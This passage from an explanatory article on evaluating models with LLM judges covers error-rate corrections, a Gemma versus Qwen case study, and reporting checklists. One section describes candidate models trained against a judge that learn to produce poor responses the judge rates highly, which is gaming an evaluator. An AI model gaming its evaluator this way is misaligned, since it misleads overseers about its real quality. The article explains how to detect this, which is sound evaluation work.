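| True rate | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Judged rate | 0.52 | 0.66 |
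| After one shared correction | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| After separate corrections | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The judged rate for A is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.52, and for B it is 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.30 ≈ 0.66. The judge therefore puts B, the worse candidate, 14 points ahead. The shared correction, which uses the average sensitivity (0.875) and specificity (0.80), increases B's false lead to 20 points.

Applying the same correction to both candidates could not have fixed their order, because it subtracts the same number from both judged rates and divides both by the same number. The divisor is less than 1, so the correction also widens the gap. The judge may have been lenient toward B because, for example, B wrote longer answers or was trained on text the judge had written.

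Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models answered math and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam with an answer key, and a judge decided which answers were correct. The table shows estimates of Gemma's lead in percentage points when Mistral Large was the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets.

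| | Math | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| One shared correction | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Separate corrections | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate samples | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the raw scores put it well behind and the shared correction put it much further behind. Neither interval came close to the true value. Separate corrections avoided a confident mistake but were too imprecise to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

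Fiedler recommends checking sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each candidate before correcting any scores. This number is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In biology it was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, which is a clear warning. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, had the same problem and was worse at judging its relative Gemma 3 than at judging Qwen.

The check isn't enough when candidates are nearly tied. In math, the difference between the two figures (0.40 and 0.52) was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead that didn't exist. A team choosing between two close candidates should therefore collect human verdicts on both.

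### When a passed test lapses

A new version of the judge makes different errors from the old one and may be worse. Some newer judges, for example, showed more position bias than the versions before them. If the team has kept its human-labeled responses, it can retest by having the new judge score them, which takes no new human work. If the judge runs on a company's servers, it is worth repeating this test from time to time even if the model's name hasn't changed.

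Candidates that are closer in quality are harder for the judge to tell apart, as they were for GPT-4 on MT-Bench. A team that calibrated its judge on a strong and a weak model will overestimate how well the judge can separate two versions of the same model.

Each **new task** needs its own test. On the skin lesion images, all of Calderon and colleagues' models passed on features related to color but did poorly on shape. On emotional support for queer youth, they all passed on sensitivity, but there were four of the ten qualities on which no model passed. A team working in several areas should test the judge in each and report how many it passed, adjusting for the number of tests.

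**Models trained to score well with the judge** are the hardest case, because the training can change the judge's error rates. Suppose 60% of a candidate's responses are good, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. The judge rates 52% of the responses as good. The team then trains the candidate to raise this score, and it learns to write bad responses that the judge rates as good. If specificity on its responses falls to 0.70, its score rises to 60% although its responses are no better. The team can't detect this from the old calibration sample, because it contains no responses from the newly trained model.

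Judges have given high scores to responses with no real content. Scores can also be inflated without deliberate cheating. Picking the best of many versions by the judge's score has a similar effect to training on that score, and so may using related models as the judge and the system being judged. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) found that language models judging search results significantly favored systems that used language models to rank them.

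A team that trains or selects candidates with one judge should evaluate the final candidate with people, or at least with an unrelated judge not used in training. It also needs new calibration responses from the trained candidate. If the judge's score keeps rising while human verdicts do not improve, further training is probably exploiting the judge.

### What to report

Google published advice on auditing judges in October 2026. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google recommends checking whether the judge gives the same output consistent scores, comparing it with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, and using more than one judge.

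The second part matters most when nearly all responses are good. If 90% of the items in a test set were valid, a judge with the error rates from the Singapore study would be right 89% of the time but would miss three quarters of the invalid ones, and its kappa would be only about 0.25. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, another Google guide, recommends refining the criteria until the experts agree on what should pass, and measuring their agreement by kappa too.

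For the third part, Google suggests using a separate judge for each criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the accuracy score, and running at least two models on the same output. Disagreement between the models is a useful warning, but they can agree and still be wrong, because different models often make the same mistakes.

Fiedler's checklist adds the details readers need to evaluate a corrected score, including how the team calibrated the judge and what the confidence intervals cover. Calderon and colleagues ask for a description of the raters and a reason for the chosen margin. The table combines this advice with the checks for bias and gives invented examples.

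| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact model version, full prompt, settings and dates of use |
| Raters | Three customer-support staff, trained for two hours; alpha between them 0.58 |
| Stability | 9% of verdicts changed with the order of responses, 4% on repetition |
| Other biases | Chose padded responses in 27 of 50 pairs; no relation to either candidate |
| Replacement test | Passed the Alternative Annotator Test on 150 items, beating two of three raters; margin of 0.15 set in advance because the raters were skilled |
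| Calibration | 100 good and 100 bad responses from each candidate, none used to write the prompt |
| Error rates | Sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70 for candidate A, with intervals; the same for B |
| Scores | A: 70% raw, 67% corrected (57% to 76%, including calibration error); the same for B |
| Comparison | Difference between A and B with its own interval, calculated on the same prompts |
| Use in training | Neither candidate was trained or selected with this judge |
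| Retesting | After any change of judge, task or training method, and every three months |

If the judge does badly on these checks, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the best result. In the example, the team could say that about two thirds of A's responses are good. If B's corrected score were 62%, with an equally wide interval, the team would need more human verdicts to say which candidate is better.
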